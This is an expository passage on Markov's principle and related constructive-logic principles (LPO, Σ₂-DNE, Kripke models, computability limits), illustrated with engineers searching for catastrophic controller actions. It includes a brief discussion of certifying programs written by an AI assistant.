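The principle's harmlessness also depends on having a procedure that tests whether an action is catastrophic. Aschieri and Manighetti study the principle in pure logic, where no procedure checks whether a basic statement like C(venting) holds. If we still apply the principle to every formula without quantifiers, we can prove that there is an action x that is catastrophic if venting or flushing is. But we cannot name such an x without knowing which of the two is catastrophic. Aschieri and Manighetti show that proofs in this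 logic still yield a finite list of candidates, here venting and flushing. In arithmetic, where a computation settles each basic statement, they recover single witnesses.

### Markov, Bishop and Brouwer

Markov's school in Russia accepted the principle but kept track of which theorems depended on it. The American mathematician Errett Bishop, whose 1967 book rebuilt much of analysis constructively, avoided it. His followers use neither the principle nor its negation, so their theorems hold both for mathematicians who accept it and for those who reject it.

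One statement equivalent to Markov's principle is that if a real number x cannot be 0, then x is a definite distance away from 0. Bridges (2026) uses this equivalent in his proofs in *Monotone convergence theorems equivalent to Markov's principle*. Suppose engineers can calculate the difference x between two pressures to any precision they like, and have proved that the pressures cannot be equal. Markov's principle then allows them to conclude that the calculation will show a difference at some precision.

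Heyting did not accept the principle, and Brouwer's work contains a refutation of a version of it for choice sequences. These are infinite sequences whose entries a mathematician chooses one after another, possibly without following any rule. Brouwer imagined an idealised mathematician, the Creating Subject, who never stops working. Let A be a statement that is still open. Every day the Creating Subject writes down 1 if it has proved A or ¬A so far, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can check the entry for a given day. The entries cannot all be 0, because for Brouwer a statement that the Creating Subject can never prove is false, so A and ¬A would both be false, which is a contradiction. Markov's principle would then give a day with the entry 1, by which the Creating Subject has settled A. Since A was arbitrary, excluded middle would hold as a general law, which Brouwer's theorems about the continuum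 refute.

Van Atten explains that the search argument fails here because the Creating Subject is free to work on what it likes, so we can know that it cannot forever fail to settle A without knowing when it will. Brouwer used such sequences in 1948 to argue that there is no hope of proving a statement of this kind, and in 1949 to refute one. The 1949 proof contained a mistake, which the logician John Myhill found and repaired. Brouwer never singled out Markov's principle, and in a 1918 paper he had in effect used a form of it.

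The refutation is still disputed. It assumes that every statement has a sequence of this kind, an assumption logicians call Kripke's schema. *Brouwer and Euclid* objects that the schema has found few adherents, if any, and that Markov's principle is consistent with the usual theories of intuitionistic analysis. Van Atten defends the schema at length. But the dispute hardly affects the engineers, because their harm test follows a fixed program. Markov originally formulated the principle for sequences that an algorithm generates, and van Atten thinks the principle is very likely valid for those.

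A counterexample among them would also be hard to find. By Markov's rule, if Heyting arithmetic proves that a testable property cannot fail for every number, it also proves that some number has the property. *Individual choice sequences* (2025) questions some proofs in Brouwer's Cambridge lectures on this ground.

### Why arithmetic does not prove it

The Kripke models with the two drain pipes and the chain of certificates do not refute Markov's principle, because the engineers have no test at the start in either model. No Kripke model with a fixed list of actions can refute it. Suppose some stage has a test result for every action and forces that the actions cannot all be safe. Then some later stage forces C(d) for an action d. But d was already on the list and had a test result, which can only have been C(d). So the earlier stage has a witness.

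In 1958, the logician Georg Kreisel proved that Heyting arithmetic does not prove Markov's principle. Heyting arithmetic does not refute the principle either, since the principle is true classically. Kreisel interpreted every statement of arithmetic as a task for a program, and every theorem of Heyting arithmetic comes with a program that performs its task. In his interpretation, the program for an implication must halt on every input of the right kind, even if the premise is false.

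Suppose there were such a program for Markov's principle:

1. Give it any list of actions with a harm test. It returns a number n, even if every action on the list is safe.
2. Apply the harm test to aₙ.
3. If aₙ is catastrophic, the list contains a catastrophic action.
4. If aₙ is safe, every action on the list is safe, because otherwise the program would have had to return a catastrophic one.
5. So we can decide, for any such list, whether it contains a catastrophic action.
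6. Now take any computer program p, and let aₙ be catastrophic if p halts at step n. By line 5, we can decide whether p ever halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every p. So Markov's principle has no program in Kreisel's interpretation, and Heyting arithmetic does not prove it. The linear search does not meet Kreisel's requirement because it runs forever on a list of safe actions. The action aₙ in line 4 would be a weakest link, since if it is safe, all the actions are safe. *Separating Markov's Principles* (Cohen, Forster and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to independence of premise, a principle that holds in Kreisel's interpretation. When the premise of an implication is a negation, this principle lets us choose the witness before we know whether the premise is true.

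Type theory, the basis of several proof checkers, does not prove the principle either. Coquand and Mannaa showed this for a version of Martin-Löf's system, using an idea of Brouwer's. They extend the theory with a symbol for a "generic" infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Let 0 in place n mean that aₙ is catastrophic, and 1 that it is safe. Only finitely many entries are known at any stage, and each of the others can still turn out to be 0 or 1. They also add a proof that the entries cannot all be 1, which causes no contradiction because a later entry can always be 0.

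The extended theory cannot prove that some entry of the generic sequence is 0. Coquand and Mannaa show that one can compute with the theory's proofs, and that such a computation looks up only finitely many entries of the sequence before it returns a definite result. For a proof that some entry is 0, the result would be a place with a 0. But suppose every entry that the computation looks up is 1. Then the place it returns either is among these entries and contains a 1, or was never looked up and could also contain a 1. Since the extended theory proves everything that the original theory proves, the original theory does not prove Markov's principle. Coquand and Mannaa also construct a consistent extension that proves the negation of the principle.

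### What counts as a test

Markov's principle is really several principles, because "the engineers have a harm test" can mean different things. Cohen and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- In the logical version, there is a proof for every n that aₙ is either catastrophic or not.
- In the Boolean version, there is a function that returns "true" or "false" for every n.
- In the computable version, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, computes that function.

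The logical version implies the Boolean version, which implies the computable version. Cohen and colleagues prove that neither implication can be reversed in variants of Martin-Löf's type theory, and a proof checker has verified their results. *Markov's Principles in Constructive Type Theory* (Forster, Kirst and colleagues), a shorter paper by four of the same five researchers, had separated the Boolean version from the computable one and left the other separation open. That paper used functions that can read from a choice sequence. Such a function may not yet have a fixed value for any input, so it can be impossible for the function to return "false" everywhere even though nobody can find an input where it returns "true". Functions that a machine computes without outside input do not have this problem.

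The logical and Boolean versions are equivalent if every rule that determines exactly one answer for each number gives a function. The Boolean and computable versions are equivalent if every function on the natural numbers is computable, as Markov's school assumed. These conditional equivalences may be why the versions are easy to mix up. Cohen and colleagues found false claims of equivalence in Wikipedia, nLab and published papers. The familiar statement that a Turing machine halts if it does not run forever is equivalent only to the computable version. That version is enough for a harm test that runs on a computer without outside input. If the test depends on an endless stream of future sensor readings, the engineers need a stronger version.

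Markov's principle can also produce a test for harm. Suppose the engineers have one procedure that eventually accepts exactly the catastrophic actions and another that eventually accepts exactly the safe ones. Either may run forever on an action it does not accept. If the engineers run both side by side on venting, the two cannot both run forever, since venting would then be neither catastrophic nor safe. By Markov's principle, one of them accepts, so together they form a harm test that always ends. This result is Post's theorem, and each version of Markov's principle is equivalent to the matching version of the theorem.

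*Modified realizability subtoposes and total Weihrauch reducibility* (2026) studies some weaker principles that don't let us find the catastrophic action. Suppose the controller has two lists of actions, and the engineers know that at most one action across both lists is catastrophic and that it is impossible for there to be none. With Markov's principle, they can search both lists in turn until they find the catastrophic action, then use the other list. The weaker principle for two lists states only that one of the lists is free of catastrophic actions. An intuitionist who accepts it can name a safe list without knowing which action on the other list is catastrophic.

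### Omniscience

The limited principle of omniscience, or LPO, is much stronger than Markov's principle. For any numbered list with a harm test, it states

∀n ¬C(aₙ) ∨ ∃n C(aₙ)

Applied to a harm test, the limited principle of omniscience (LPO) is the claim that either every action is safe or some action is catastrophic. A constructive proof of LPO would be a method that takes any harm test and either proves the whole infinite list of actions safe or returns a catastrophic one. Bishop chose the word "omniscience" because such a method seems to require surveying infinitely many results at once.

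Goldbach's conjecture shows the difference between LPO and Markov's principle. Call an even number "catastrophic" if it is a counterexample to the conjecture. LPO implies that either the conjecture is true or there is a counterexample. While the conjecture is open, Markov's principle doesn't let us conclude anything about it. If someone refuted it by an indirect argument that contained no counterexample, Markov's principle would let us conclude that there is one, and we could find it by checking 4, 6, 8 and so on.

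The weak limited principle of omniscience, WLPO, is a weaker version of LPO:

∀n ¬C(aₙ) ∨ ¬∀n ¬C(aₙ)

Either every action is safe, or not every action is safe. WLPO decides the question without supplying a catastrophic action.

LPO is equivalent to WLPO and Markov's principle together. Under LPO, either every action is safe or some action is catastrophic. The second case implies that not every action is safe, so WLPO follows. Markov's principle also follows, because its premise, that not every action is safe, rules out the first case. Conversely, under WLPO, either every action is safe or not every action is safe. In the second case, Markov's principle supplies a catastrophic action, so LPO follows.

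So LPO combines a decision and a search, and Markov's principle gives only the search and does not imply the decision. *A Foundation for Synthetic Stone Duality* (2024) describes a system in which Markov's principle holds and WLPO is false. In this system, a function that decided whether a list is entirely safe could depend on only finitely many test results, so it would give the same answer for a list of safe actions and for a list whose first catastrophic action comes after those results.

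The constructive schools divide over Markov's principle, but none of them accepts LPO. *Constructive Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory and the limited principle of omniscience* (2013) notes that LPO is incompatible with both Brouwer's mathematics and Russian constructivism. For Markov's school, the reason is again the halting problem. If every function is computable, a function that decided whether any given list contains a catastrophic action would give us a program that decides whether any given program halts. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) shows that LPO is also equivalent to the infinite pigeonhole principle, which looks innocent to a classical mathematician. This is the principle that if two sets of numbers together are infinite, at least one of them is infinite.

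Some infinite collections do allow a search that always ends. *Compact totally separated types* (Escardó, 2026) is about such collections. For example, suppose the controller's only choice is how long to wait before it opens a valve, which can be any whole number of seconds, starting from 0, or forever. It receives this instruction as an endless stream of digits, one per second, where 1 means "keep waiting", the first 0 means "open now", and every digit after that is also 0. The harm test always gives an answer for such a stream, even if nobody knows yet whether the stream contains a 0.

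To search all the delays, we build one special stream. Its digit for second n is 1 if the delays from 0 to n seconds have all tested safe, and 0 otherwise. Then we test this stream:

- If the answer is "catastrophic", the stream is itself a catastrophic instruction.
- If the answer is "safe", every delay is safe. Suppose some finite delay were catastrophic. The special stream would then be the shortest such delay, and the answer would have been "catastrophic". So all finite delays are safe, the special stream tells the controller to wait forever, and the test has just shown that this is safe too.

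The method works because the test must also handle streams that are still undecided. If the special stream is catastrophic, we may not know whether it is a number of seconds or "forever". As Escardó points out, the claim that every such stream is one or the other is equivalent to LPO.

### No time limit

Even if the engineers accept Markov's principle, it does not tell them how long the search will take. Sometimes they can find out. Suppose action aₙ is to send n pulses into a vessel, where the k-th pulse raises the pressure by 1/k bar, and the vessel bursts above 10 bar. The test consists of adding fractions. To see that some action is catastrophic, group them:

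1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

Each bracket adds more than 1/2. After 2¹⁸ = 262,144 pulses there are 17 brackets, so the pressure is above 1 + 1/2 + 17/2 = 10 bar. The proof therefore shows that the search takes at most 262,144 pulses, though it actually stops much earlier, at 12,367.

No general method can supply a time limit for every harm test. Let p be any computer program that runs without input, and let aₙ be the action of running p for n steps. Suppose the plant is wired so that the main valve bursts when p halts. Then aₙ is catastrophic if p halts within n steps. The harm test simulates p for n steps away from the plant, so it always ends. If p halts, the position of the first catastrophic action is the number of steps p takes.

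Suppose there were a computable function B such that every program of length L that halts does so within B(L) steps. We could then decide whether any given program p halts by computing B(L) for its length L and simulating p for that many steps. If p had not halted by then, it never would. Turing's theorem rules out such a decision procedure, so B cannot exist.

For a single program that halts, some limit is large enough. There are only finitely many programs of each length, so classically there is a limit large enough for every halting program of that length. But no program can compute these limits for all lengths.

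The Hungarian mathematician Tibor Radó studied such limits in 1962 under the name "busy beaver". He used Turing machines that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape, initially full of 0s, and measured their size by their number of internal states. Here is a machine with two states, A and B:

| State | Digit read | Digit written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
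| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

Start in state A and call the first square 0, with negative numbers to its left:

1. In state A, the machine reads 0 on square 0, writes 1 and moves right.
2. In state B, it reads 0 on square 1, writes 1 and moves left.
3. In state A, it reads 1 on square 0 and moves left.
4. In state B, it reads 0 on square −1, writes 1 and moves left.
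5. In state A, it reads 0 on square −2, writes 1 and moves right.
6. In state B, it reads 1 on square −1 and halts.

So a₀ to a₅ are safe, and a₆ is the first catastrophic action. Every two-state machine that halts does so within 6 steps. If the engineers know that the controller runs a two-state machine, they can therefore stop testing after a₆, because if a₆ is safe, all the actions are safe.

The limit is 21 steps for machines with three states, 107 for four states, and 47,176,870 for five states, which an online collaboration proved in 2024. One machine with six states halts after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). If the plant ran this machine, an engineer who had proved only that it could not run forever could use Markov's principle to conclude that some action is catastrophic, but no physical computer could reach that action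 by testing actions in order.

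## When actions cannot be listed or harm cannot be tested

Markov's search needs a list that contains every action and a harm test that always ends. Suppose the engineers have the test, but the plant is still growing and nobody has a complete list. Then the step from "not every action is safe" to "some action is catastrophic" can fail with only two actions. ("Safe" still means "not catastrophic".)

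### The action that arrives on Tuesday

On Monday, the controller can only vent, which is harmless. On Tuesday, a contractor connects a flushing line, so the controller can also flush, which is catastrophic. In the Kripke model of this plant, Monday's domain contains only venting, and Tuesday's contains both actions.

- Both days force ∀x (C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)). Venting is harmless on both days, and Tuesday forces C(flushing) as soon as flushing exists.
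- Monday forces ¬∀x ¬C(x). "Every action is safe" is also a claim about Tuesday, and flushing refutes it there.
- Monday does not force ∃x C(x), because venting is the only action that exists on Monday.

In the two-drain-pipe example, both actions were on the list, but the engineers could not tell which was unsafe. Here they could recognize the unsafe action at once, but it does not exist yet.

If the engineers meant only Monday's actions by "every", "not every action is safe" would be false on Monday. So a proof that not every action of a growing system is safe may not be about the actions the system has now.

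### What a fixed domain adds

No Kripke model with a fixed list and a harm test can behave like this. Logicians express what the fixed list contributes by the constant domain axiom, in which A does not mention x:

∀x (A ∨ B(x)) → A ∨ ∀x B(x)

It holds in every model with a fixed domain. Take a stage that forces the left side. If it forces A, we are done. If not, it forces B(d) for every object d. Later stages keep these facts and add no objects, so the stage forces ∀x B(x).

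Fujiwara and Kurahashi (2020), in *Refining the arithmetical hierarchy of classical principles*, apply the axiom to predicates with a test. With "some action is catastrophic" for A and "x is not catastrophic" for B(x), the argument runs as follows:

1. For every x, C(x) or ¬C(x), by the harm test.
2. If C(x), then ∃y C(y). So for every x, ∃y C(y) or ¬C(x).
3. By the axiom, ∃y C(y) or ∀x ¬C(x).
4. Not every action is safe, which rules out ∀x ¬C(x).
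5. So ∃y C(y).

In the growing plant, only line 3 fails. Both days force line 2, but Monday forces neither half of line 3. So when harm is decidable in a Kripke model, only the growth of the domain can block the step to a catastrophic action.

An intuitionist would not accept this as a proof of Markov's principle. For a numbered list of actions, line 3 is the limited principle of omniscience, and we reach it without using the premise that the actions cannot all be safe. Fujiwara and Kurahashi show that over Heyting arithmetic the axiom is as strong as the full law of excluded middle. Equations between numbers are decidable, "and", "or" and "implies" preserve decidability, and the argument in lines 1 to 3 shows that adding a quantifier preserves it too. So every arithmetical statement becomes decidable.

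A Kripke model of Heyting arithmetic obeys classical logic if its domain is fixed, so Markov's principle can fail only in models where new "numbers" appear at later stages. This is odd, because the natural numbers look like the best possible example of a fixed domain. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on exist at every stage, so any new number must be larger than all of them. An action with such a number has infinitely many others before it, and a search in order never reaches it. Moschovakis remarks that Markov's principle depends on what the natural numbers are and, implicitly, on their order, and that in mathematical practice, classical or constructive, all integers are standard. A defender of the principle can therefore reply that these models are not about the numbers people use to count actions.

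### A new pump every day

We can also state Markov's principle for an arbitrary domain, without numbering the actions:

∀x (C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)) ∧ ¬∀x ¬C(x) → ∃x C(x)

Moschovakis thinks this general form can have no convincing constructive justification, because it is no longer connected to the natural numbers. If the actions don't come in a numbered order, we can't justify the step by appealing to a search through them.

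In the plant with the flushing line, the principle fails only on Monday. Moschovakis gives a model in which some case of it fails at every stage. To picture it, suppose that a plant starts with pump 0 and receives one more pump every day, so that it has pumps 0 to n on day n. Starting pump n + 1 wrecks pump n, and no pump does any other damage. Consider pump n on the day it arrives:

- For every pump on site, the engineers can test whether it wrecks pump n.
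- It is impossible that no pump ever wrecks pump n, because pump n + 1 arrives tomorrow.
- No pump on site wrecks pump n.

So the principle fails for the newest pump. Tomorrow it will hold for this pump and fail for the next one. No stage forces the claim that the principle holds for all pumps, so every stage forces the negation of that claim.

For a single claim such as "some action is catastrophic", intuitionistic logic proves the double negation of Markov's principle, because the premise already implies ¬¬∃x C(x), so nobody can refute any single instance. But it is consistent to deny that the principle holds for all pumps at once, and an engineer who adopted the general form would contradict a consistent description of this plant. The results that make Markov's principle look harmless in arithmetic do not rule out this contradiction.

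### Listing every action in advance

One objection is that these plants grow only because of how we describe them. The controller is a computer, and every instruction it can send is a finite string of symbols. We can list all such strings now, ordered by length and then alphabetically. The string "flush" was already on that list on Monday, before the contractor came.

Pérez-Acle (2026) uses a domain of this kind in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. The domain consists of all valid program codes, including those of programs nobody has written yet, and an algorithm can check whether a given code is valid.

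Michael Dummett's idea of an indefinitely extensible concept suggests a reply. A concept is indefinitely extensible if, given any definite collection of things that fall under it, we can describe another that does too. The real numbers are a standard example, because Cantor's diagonal argument takes any list of them and constructs one that is not on the list. Dummett argued that statements about everything that falls under such a concept obey intuitionistic rather than classical logic. If "action" is such a concept, a list of codes fixes which strings there are, but not which will later count as actions. For example, the string "flush" has no effect on Monday, and the contractor then turns it into an action.

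The result about fixed domains shows what the objector has to give up. Suppose we put the string "flush" on Monday's list. If the engineers record it as harmless because nothing happens, they will have to withdraw that result on Tuesday, which means it was never about the action they care about. If they wait for the flushing line before judging the string, the list is complete, but they cannot yet test one of its entries for harm. If they can already tell on Monday that the string will be catastrophic, they have their witness. So the objector can have a complete list, but in this plant the engineers then lose their harm test.

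The objection succeeds when the effect of each string never changes. Pérez-Acle assumes this by fixing the programming environment and the meanings of its forbidden operation and outputs. A list of strings doesn't help much with a plant that keeps buying equipment. Still, Dummett's definition fits such a plant only loosely, since the contractor doesn't construct the action of flushing from the collection of older actions. "Action" may be merely open-ended. "Safe program" fits the definition better, because Pérez-Acle shows how to use any mechanically checkable list of safe programs to construct a safe program that is not on it.

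### Harm that watching can confirm

Programs in a fixed environment can be listed, but there may be no way to test whether they are harmful. Pérez-Acle studies three rules for the gatekeeper. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe, must not reveal a secret, and must eventually answer every request. All three rules cover everything a program might ever do, but they differ in logical form, which determines whether Markov's principle can produce a violation.

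For the safety rule, let B(p, t) mean that program p opens the safe within t steps. Anyone can check this by running p for t steps in a simulator. Then

- p is safe if ∀t ¬B(p, t);
- p is unsafe if ∃t B(p, t).

The engineers have no harm test for programs, because an algorithm that could decide for every program whether it is unsafe would solve the halting problem. But suppose they have proved that not every program on the list is safe. They can then run program 0 for one step, then program 0 for two steps and program 1 for one, then program 0 for three steps, program 1 for two and program 2 for one, and so on. Each check ends, and the search eventually reaches every pair of a program and a number of steps. The pairs cannot all pass, so by Markov's principle the search finds a program p and a time t such that p opens the safe within t steps.

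The engineers might watch program 0 forever if they tested the programs one after another, so they have to switch between programs. With this change, Markov's principle no longer needs a harm test. It only needs harm to be confirmable, meaning that an algorithm eventually accepts every catastrophic action but may run forever on the others.

Logicians classify such statements by their quantifiers. A Σ₁ statement, such as "p is unsafe", means that some number passes a test, and a Π₁ statement, such as "p is safe", means that every number passes. In Heyting arithmetic, we can cancel a double negation in front of any Π₁ statement but not, in general, in front of a Σ₁ statement, as *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) records. Markov's principle is double-negation elimination for Σ₁ statements, or Σ₁-DNE.

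Fujiwara and Kurahashi mention a case in which Heyting arithmetic cannot make the inference without it. Heyting arithmetic can express the claim that none of its own proofs ends in a contradiction. From the negation of that claim, it cannot derive that some proof does end in a contradiction, even though anyone can check mechanically whether a given text is such a proof.

### Requests that never get an answer

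Let A(p, n, t) mean that program p has answered request n within t steps. For the response rule,

- p complies if ∀n ∃t A(p, n, t);
- p violates the rule if ∃n ∀t ¬A(p, n, t).

A violation now has the form "some n, for all t", which makes it a Σ₂ statement. Suppose the engineers have proved that p does not answer every request, and they want to find a request that it never answers. A search doesn't help, because after watching request 5 for a million steps without an answer, they still don't know whether one will come.

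Markov's principle takes them part of the way. Let S(n) mean that request n gets an answer, ∃t A(p, n, t). By Markov's principle, if an answer cannot fail to come, it comes, so S is stable. This closes the shift gap, and the engineers can conclude that it is impossible for no request to go unanswered:

¬¬∃n ∀t ¬A(p, n, t)

The witness gap remains, and closing it for every program requires double-negation elimination for Σ₂ statements (Σ₂-DNE). Fujiwara and Kurahashi prove that Σ₂-DNE is also exactly what the whole step from ¬∀n ∃t to ∃n ∀t ¬ requires. It is enough because it closes the gap and also includes Markov's principle. It is necessary because the step always includes the inference across the gap.

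Σ₂-DNE is strictly stronger than Markov's principle. An example shows why. Take any program q, which may or may not open the safe at some point. Write a program p that treats request n like this:

1. Simulate q for n steps. If q opens the safe in that time, never answer.
2. Otherwise keep simulating q, and answer as soon as q opens the safe.

Program p does not answer every request. Suppose it did. Then it answers request 0, so q opens the safe, say at step s. But then p never answers request s, which contradicts the assumption. This proof is constructive and doesn't use Markov's principle.

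Suppose somebody names a request n that p never answers. We can then simulate q for n steps. If q opens the safe within those steps, q is unsafe. If it doesn't, it never will, because if q opened the safe later, p would answer request n. So anyone who can name an unanswered request can decide whether q ever opens the safe. By Turing's theorem, no program can do this for every q. We therefore have a method for proving, for every q, that an unanswered request "cannot fail to exist", but no method that finds one for every q.

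In classical logic, p must leave some request unanswered, because q either opens the safe at some step or never does. If q opens the safe at step s, p leaves request s and all later ones unanswered. If q never opens the safe, p leaves every request unanswered, including request 0. We do not know which case holds.

Markov's principle cannot supply this knowledge. Even with the principle added, a proof in Heyting arithmetic that every q has such a request would yield a program that finds one. *An Arithmetical Hierarchy of the Law of Excluded Middle and Related Principles* (Akama, Berardi and colleagues, 2004) compares many such principles by what they prove over Heyting arithmetic. Σ₂-DNE implies excluded middle for Σ₁ statements, such as "q opens the safe or it doesn't", but Markov's principle does not. *Note on Π⁰ₙ₊₁-LEM, Σ⁰ₙ₊₁-LEM and Σ⁰ₙ₊₁-DNE* (Moschovakis, 2018) shows that the separations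 between these principles still hold in a standard formal system for Brouwer's analysis, so Markov's principle does not imply excluded middle for Σ₁ statements even with Brouwer's extra assumptions about choice sequences.

The search would work again if the engineers had an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell correctly whether a request will ever get an answer. They could then check the requests in order and stop at the first one that will never get an answer. *Local operators in topos theory and separation of semi-classical axioms* (2024) counts interpretations that give programs this kind of extra information among the methods closely related to the hierarchy.

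Suppose a program may revise its answers, and the rule is that for every request there is a time after which the answer never changes. A violation then has the form "some n, for all t, some later u", and finding one requires Σ₃-DNE, a higher level of the hierarchy. Fujiwara and Kurahashi's equivalence holds at every level, and the levels lead gradually from Heyting arithmetic to classical arithmetic. *Prenex Normal Form Theorems in Semi-Classical Arithmetic* (2021) corrected an error in the theorem that Akama and colleagues used to justify considering only statements with all their quantifiers in front.

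Adding a deadline to the response rule lets the engineers use Markov's principle. If every request must get an answer within 1,000 steps, they can test each request by running the program for 1,000 steps. Once they know that the program cannot meet every deadline, they can search for a request that it doesn't answer in time. But the deadline changes the rule, because a program that answers after 1,001 steps violates the new rule and may comply with the old one.

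### Leaks by silence

Under the confidentiality rule, a program receives one secret bit, 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values. It complies if the complete sequence is the same for both secrets. Pérez-Acle's imagined observer sees only the values and their order, so a program may publish faster with one secret than with the other. A program therefore complies if every value it publishes with either secret is eventually published at the same position with the other. This condition again has the form "for all, some".

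A leak is a published value that never gets a match. Some leaks are easy to confirm. If the third value is 7 with one secret and 8 with the other, two finite runs prove the leak, and Markov's principle is enough to find it. Leaks are harder to confirm when one run publishes a third value and the other never does, because a run that will never publish again looks the same as a slow one. For these leaks, the engineers need Σ₂-DNE again.

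Pérez-Acle also asks whether compliance is confirmable. The following table combines his answers with the logical forms:

| Rule | A violation means | Form of a violation | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | At some time, the program has opened the safe | Σ₁ | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Some published value never gets a match | Σ₂ | No | No |
| Response | Some request never gets an answer | Σ₂ | No | No |

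He proves the negative answers by reduction from the halting problem. He also shows that these levels are exact, so no rewording can express leaks or unanswered requests as Σ₁ statements.

### A valve with a continuous range of settings

Suppose now that the controller can open a valve by x, where x is any real number from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Let L(x) be the resulting pressure in bar, which the engineers can calculate to any precision they like. An opening x is catastrophic if L(x) exceeds a threshold θ.

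Both conditions of Markov's principle fail. No list contains every opening, by Cantor's argument. There is also no test for harm, because if L(x) is exactly θ, calculating it digit by digit never shows whether the pressure is above the threshold. The claim L(x) > θ is itself an existence claim. Kohlenbach explains in *On weak Markov's principle* that it means L(x) ≥ θ + 1/(n + 1) for some natural number n, which is constructively stronger than the claim that L(x) ≤ θ is false.

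If L is continuous, so that nearby openings give nearby pressures, the engineers can still get from a proof that not every opening keeps the pressure at or below θ to an opening that raises it above θ.

1. List all pairs (q, n), where q is a fraction between 0 and 1 and n is a positive whole number.
2. For each pair, calculate L(q) − θ with an error of at most 1/n, and check whether the result is above 1/n. This check always ends.
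3. If a pair passes the check, L(q) > θ.
4. Suppose no pair passes. Then L(q) ≤ θ for every fraction q, because any excess is larger than 2/n for some n, and that pair would have passed. Every opening has fractions arbitrarily close to it, so by continuity L(x) ≤ θ for every x. This contradicts what the engineers have proved.
5. By Markov's principle, some pair passes.

So the fractions replace a list of all the openings, and the pairs replace a test for harm. The pressure must vary continuously with the opening. If it jumped above θ at only one irrational opening, the search through the fractions would never end.

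We also need Markov's principle here. If the pressure is the same number c for every opening, any opening will do as an example, and the step reduces to the claim that c > θ whenever c ≤ θ is impossible. This claim is equivalent to Markov's principle for computed sequences of digits. Kohlenbach studies a weaker claim, which starts from a stronger assumption. A real number a is called pseudo-positive if, for every real number x, either x cannot fail to be above 0 or x cannot fail to be below a. Weak Markov's principle states that every pseudo-positive number is positive. It holds in both Markov's and Brouwer's mathematics, but Kohlenbach proves that it cannot be derived in a formal system strong enough for large parts of Bishop's mathematics.

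### A margin instead of a principle

Bishop's followers can find an unsafe opening if they have a safety margin and L is uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for any desired accuracy, there is one distance such that any two openings in the range within that distance of each other have values of L that agree to that accuracy. For example, L is uniformly continuous if the pressures at two openings that differ by d never differ by more than 30d bar.

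The engineers calculate the pressure at 151 openings, 0, 1/150, 2/150 and so on up to 1, each with an error of at most 0.1 bar. Let g be the opening with the highest calculated pressure. Every opening x is within 1/300 of one of the 151, so its pressure is at most 0.1 bar above the pressure there. Adding the calculation error for that opening and the one for g, we get

L(x) ≤ L(g) + 0.3 for every x.

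So the pressure at opening g is within 0.3 bar of the worst possible. With a finer grid and better calculations, the engineers can get as close to the worst as they like.

Now suppose the vessel bursts above 10 bar, and the engineers have proved that not every opening keeps the pressure at or below 10.3 bar. If the highest calculated pressure were 10.1 bar or less, every opening would keep the pressure at or below 10.3 bar, which they have ruled out. So the highest calculated pressure is above 10.1 bar, and L(g) is above 10 bar. They have found a catastrophic opening without Markov's principle, and they knew beforehand that it would take 151 calculations. Without the 0.3 bar margin, a proof that not every opening keeps the pressure at or below 10 bar doesn't tell them beforehand how many calculations they might need.

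### The worst opening

Being within 0.3 bar of the worst opening is different from having the worst opening. Classically, a continuous function on the range from 0 to 1 always reaches its maximum somewhere. In 1959, the Swiss mathematician Ernst Specker showed that a computable function can reach its maximum without doing so at any computable point. Here is one way to build such a pressure curve:

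1. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some of them calculate an opening: asked for any precision, they return a fraction that close to it.
2. Run all programs side by side, and ask program e for an error of at most 1/2ᵉ⁺⁴. Whenever it returns a fraction r, mark the interval of openings less than 1/2ᵉ⁺³ away from r.
3. Start with a constant pressure of 1 bar. For the first marked interval, subtract a dent that is 1/2 bar deep in the middle and vanishes at the ends. For the second, subtract a dent of 1/4 bar, for the third 1/8 bar, and so on.

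The pressure is uniformly continuous, and it is computable because all the dents after the first n together lower it by at most 1/2ⁿ bar. Some program calculates each computable opening, so each one lies inside a marked interval, where the pressure is below 1 bar. But program e adds an interval of length at most 1/2ᵉ⁺², so the total marked length is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. At least half of the range remains unmarked, and there the pressure is exactly 1 bar.

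So the worst openings make up at least half of the range, and no program can calculate any of them. An engineer who chose the binary digits of the opening by tossing a coin forever would hit one with a probability of at least one half. Having so many worst openings is part of the problem, because if a computable pressure curve has only one, a program can find it to any precision by calculating the pressure on finer and finer grids and discarding the parts of the range where it is definitely lower than somewhere else.

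The result in this example also depends on whether "catastrophic" includes the threshold. If an opening is catastrophic when the pressure reaches 1 bar, then classically at least half of all openings are catastrophic, but for Markov's school, whose real numbers are all computable, every opening is safe. If an opening is catastrophic when the pressure is above 0.999 bar, both sides agree that catastrophic openings exist, and a fine enough grid contains one.

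## Getting a specific action out of a classical proof

Engineers who reject Markov's principle can still often find a catastrophic action if they have a proof that not every action is safe. The principle would let them conclude that a catastrophic action exists merely from the fact that not every action is safe. But a proof contains more information than the fact it establishes. If the proof uses only the axioms of arithmetic, we can rewrite it to produce the number of a catastrophic action.

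Suppose again that the actions have numbers, that "safe" means "not catastrophic", and that a calculation settles for each n whether C(n) holds.

### Markov's rule

Markov's rule for Heyting arithmetic is a statement about what the theory proves:

If Heyting arithmetic proves ¬∀n ¬C(n), then it also proves ∃n C(n).

*Dialectica Logical Principles* (Trotta, Spadetto and de Paiva, 2021) gives a version with "safe" as the basic notion. If ¬∀x S(x) has a proof and S contains no quantifiers, then ∃x ¬S(x) also has a proof. This is the disputed step from "not every action is safe" to "some action is unsafe", restricted to cases where the premise has a proof.

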